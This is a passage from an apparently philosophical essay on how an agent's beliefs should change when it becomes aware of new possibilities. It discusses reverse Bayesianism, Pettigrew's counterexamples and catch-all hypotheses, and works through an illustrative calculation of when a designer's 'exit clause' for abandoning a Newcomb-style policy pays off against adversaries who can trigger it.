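Alice's decision depends entirely on whether her revised *p* is above 1/10, and the definition of open-mindedness doesn't include a rule for setting *p*. The best-known partial answer is Karni and Vierø's *reverse Bayesianism*, which requires an agent who becomes aware of a new possibility to keep the probabilities of the old ones in the same ratios.

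Even if this is right, it doesn't settle which policy the designer should choose. Suppose her prior gives ordinary predictors 1% of encounters and unpredicted boxes 99%, and then she thinks of anti-predictors. Reverse Bayesianism requires her to keep the ratio at 1 to 99, but it doesn't specify how much probability to take from both for anti-predictors. That amount matters because, with 99% accurate predictors, one-boxing stops being the better policy once anti-predictors get about 0.9%.

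Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, argues that the ratios needn't stay the same either. He borrows a counterexample from Anna Mahtani. You are staying with Bob, a tenant, and you hear somebody singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so you give probability ½ to "Bob" and ½ to "a tenant". Then you realize there may be another tenant. If the old ratios stay fixed, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, which leaves no probability for the other tenant.

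A narrower version of the rule, which covers only the most specific possibilities, avoids this result. Pettigrew argues against that version with the example of someone who thinks a friend is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then learns that there are two kinds of liberal. With no information about how common any group is, this person might reasonably assign each of the four groups a probability of one quarter. "Liberal" is then twice as probable as "conservative", although the two started out equal.

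The same reasoning would make Alice easy to manipulate. If she divides probability equally among the types she can list, and she can list one normal type and one crazy type, *p* is ½ and she swerves. If somebody then teaches her to distinguish ten kinds of normal predictor, *p* falls to 1/11 and she dares, even though she has learned nothing about how common crazy opponents are.

Reverse Bayesianism still has supporters, and *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) lists them alongside its critics. Pettigrew takes six arguments that support Bayes' rule as the response to new evidence and applies them to awareness growth, where they no longer agree. Some place no limits on the new probabilities. Others place such weak limits that they permit bizarre revisions, and one way of extending the first argument would require the agent to keep every old probability unchanged. Pettigrew doesn't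 propose a replacement for Reverse Bayesianism, and he concludes that rationality constrains our response to new ideas much less than our response to new evidence.

An agent can plan its response to each piece of evidence it might receive, but it can't plan for an idea it hasn't had. As Pettigrew points out, considering the idea would already be awareness growth. The agent can still be disposed to respond to new ideas in a certain way without having any of them in mind. A designer who wants an open-minded agent has to build in such a disposition, but she can't test it on the ideas that matter most, because she hasn't had them either.

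The designer could reserve some probability for a *catch-all*, the proposition that the truth is something she hasn't thought of. Many philosophers consider catch-alls defective because there seems to be no basis for giving them any particular probability. De Canson disagrees and argues that standard Bayesianism can use them to represent awareness growth. But if the designer gave the catch-all 5%, she still wouldn't know which policy it favored, since it might contain more anti-predictors or more beings that reward one-boxing.

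Macé and colleagues would like agents to have general principles for setting a prior over the possibilities they are aware of, such as favoring simple hypotheses. Alice, for example, might ask what evolutionary processes produce the opponents she could meet, and how often those processes produce crazy ones. In the discussion of Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a supporter of the proposal comments that they always meant an agent to revise its prior in two ways, by becoming aware of new possibilities and by reflecting on such principles. An agent that does both can recover from both a gap in its prior and a bad rule for setting priors. But a clever argument about principles could then change its policy as easily as a surprising move could.

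### Would an open-minded agent stay open-minded?

Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would need at least one of three reasons to close its mind. Open-mindedness might take too much computing power, or the agent might fear ending up with beliefs or preferences that it now rejects. Other parties might also treat closed-minded agents better, perhaps because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and is therefore a more convincing commitment.

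The last reason applies to Alice before the game starts, and it shows how an agent could close its mind for a bad reason. Suppose she is unaware of crazy opponents but realizes that a surprise could make her change her policy. She can see that normal predictors might exploit this, but not that it would help her avoid crashes with opponents she hasn't conceived of. Unless she allows for opponents she can't describe, being closed-minded will look strictly better to her.

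Soto sees open-minded updatelessness as a way of asking which partial commitments look good given what we know about game theory so far. He doesn't think it removes the trade-off between learning and holding firm. A commenter on Soto's essay distinguishes two cases. If the agent knows of specific ways in which open-mindedness could hurt it, and gives them enough weight, then by open-minded reasoning it should stop being open-minded. If it knows of none, it has no reason to assume that open-mindedness will do more harm than good. A designer who has read about Chicken is in the first case because she knows exactly how an opponent could exploit her agent, so she has to estimate how often that will happen.

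### What an exit clause is worth

Suppose the designer is considering an exit clause like the one for biased coins, but for mistakes about predictors. (The calculation that follows uses invented figures and does not come from the literature.) She thinks there is a 10% chance that she is wrong. If she is, the agent detects this 80% of the time, and leaving the policy then saves $10,000 per encounter. If she is right, leaving costs $8,800 per encounter, which was the advantage of one-boxing when one encounter in 100 involved a 99% accurate predictor. Write *f* for the chance of a false alarm when she is right. The clause is worth

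0.1 × 0.8 × $10,000 − 0.9 × *f* × $8,800 = $800 − $7,920*f*

per encounter, which is positive as long as *f* is below about 10%.

| False-alarm rate when the designer is right | Value of the clause per encounter |
|---|---|
| 0% | +$800 |
| 5% | +$404 |
| 10% | +$8 |
| 20% | −$784 |
| 100% | −$7,120 |

In the bottom row, an adversary can always cause a false alarm. Newcomb's predictor might have a motive to do this if she had to supply the million herself. She could tell the agent about anti-predictors, foresee that it would take both boxes, and leave the opaque box empty. The agent's visit would then cost her $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

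The clause can be a bad idea even if adversaries are uncommon. Suppose that when the designer is right, a false alarm occurs 2% of the time without any interference, so *f* is 0.02. If adversaries who can always cause a false alarm are present in a share *a* of those cases, *f* rises to 0.02 + 0.98*a*. The clause is then worth having only if *a* is below about 8%.

If an adversary can always trigger a clause, including it is never the designer's best option, however likely she is to be wrong. With *f* at 100%, the clause beats having no clause only if she is more than 52% likely to be wrong, but above 47% she would do better to build a two-boxer.

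In Chicken, the normal predictor triggers Alice's revision every time, but revising can still be worthwhile. She loses only 1 by swerving against a normal predictor and saves 9 by swerving against a crazy opponent, so she gains on average if more than a tenth of her opponents are crazy. But she would do equally well with a simple policy of swerving whenever an opponent dares, because revising always leads her to swerve.

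An exit clause is most useful when the agent can tell real mistakes from staged ones. The designer can't measure this ability just by testing how often the agent raises false alarms when no one is trying to fool it. Nobody has a reason to stage a mistake for an agent that will never leave its policy, so adversaries may appear only after she has added the clause and others have learned of it.
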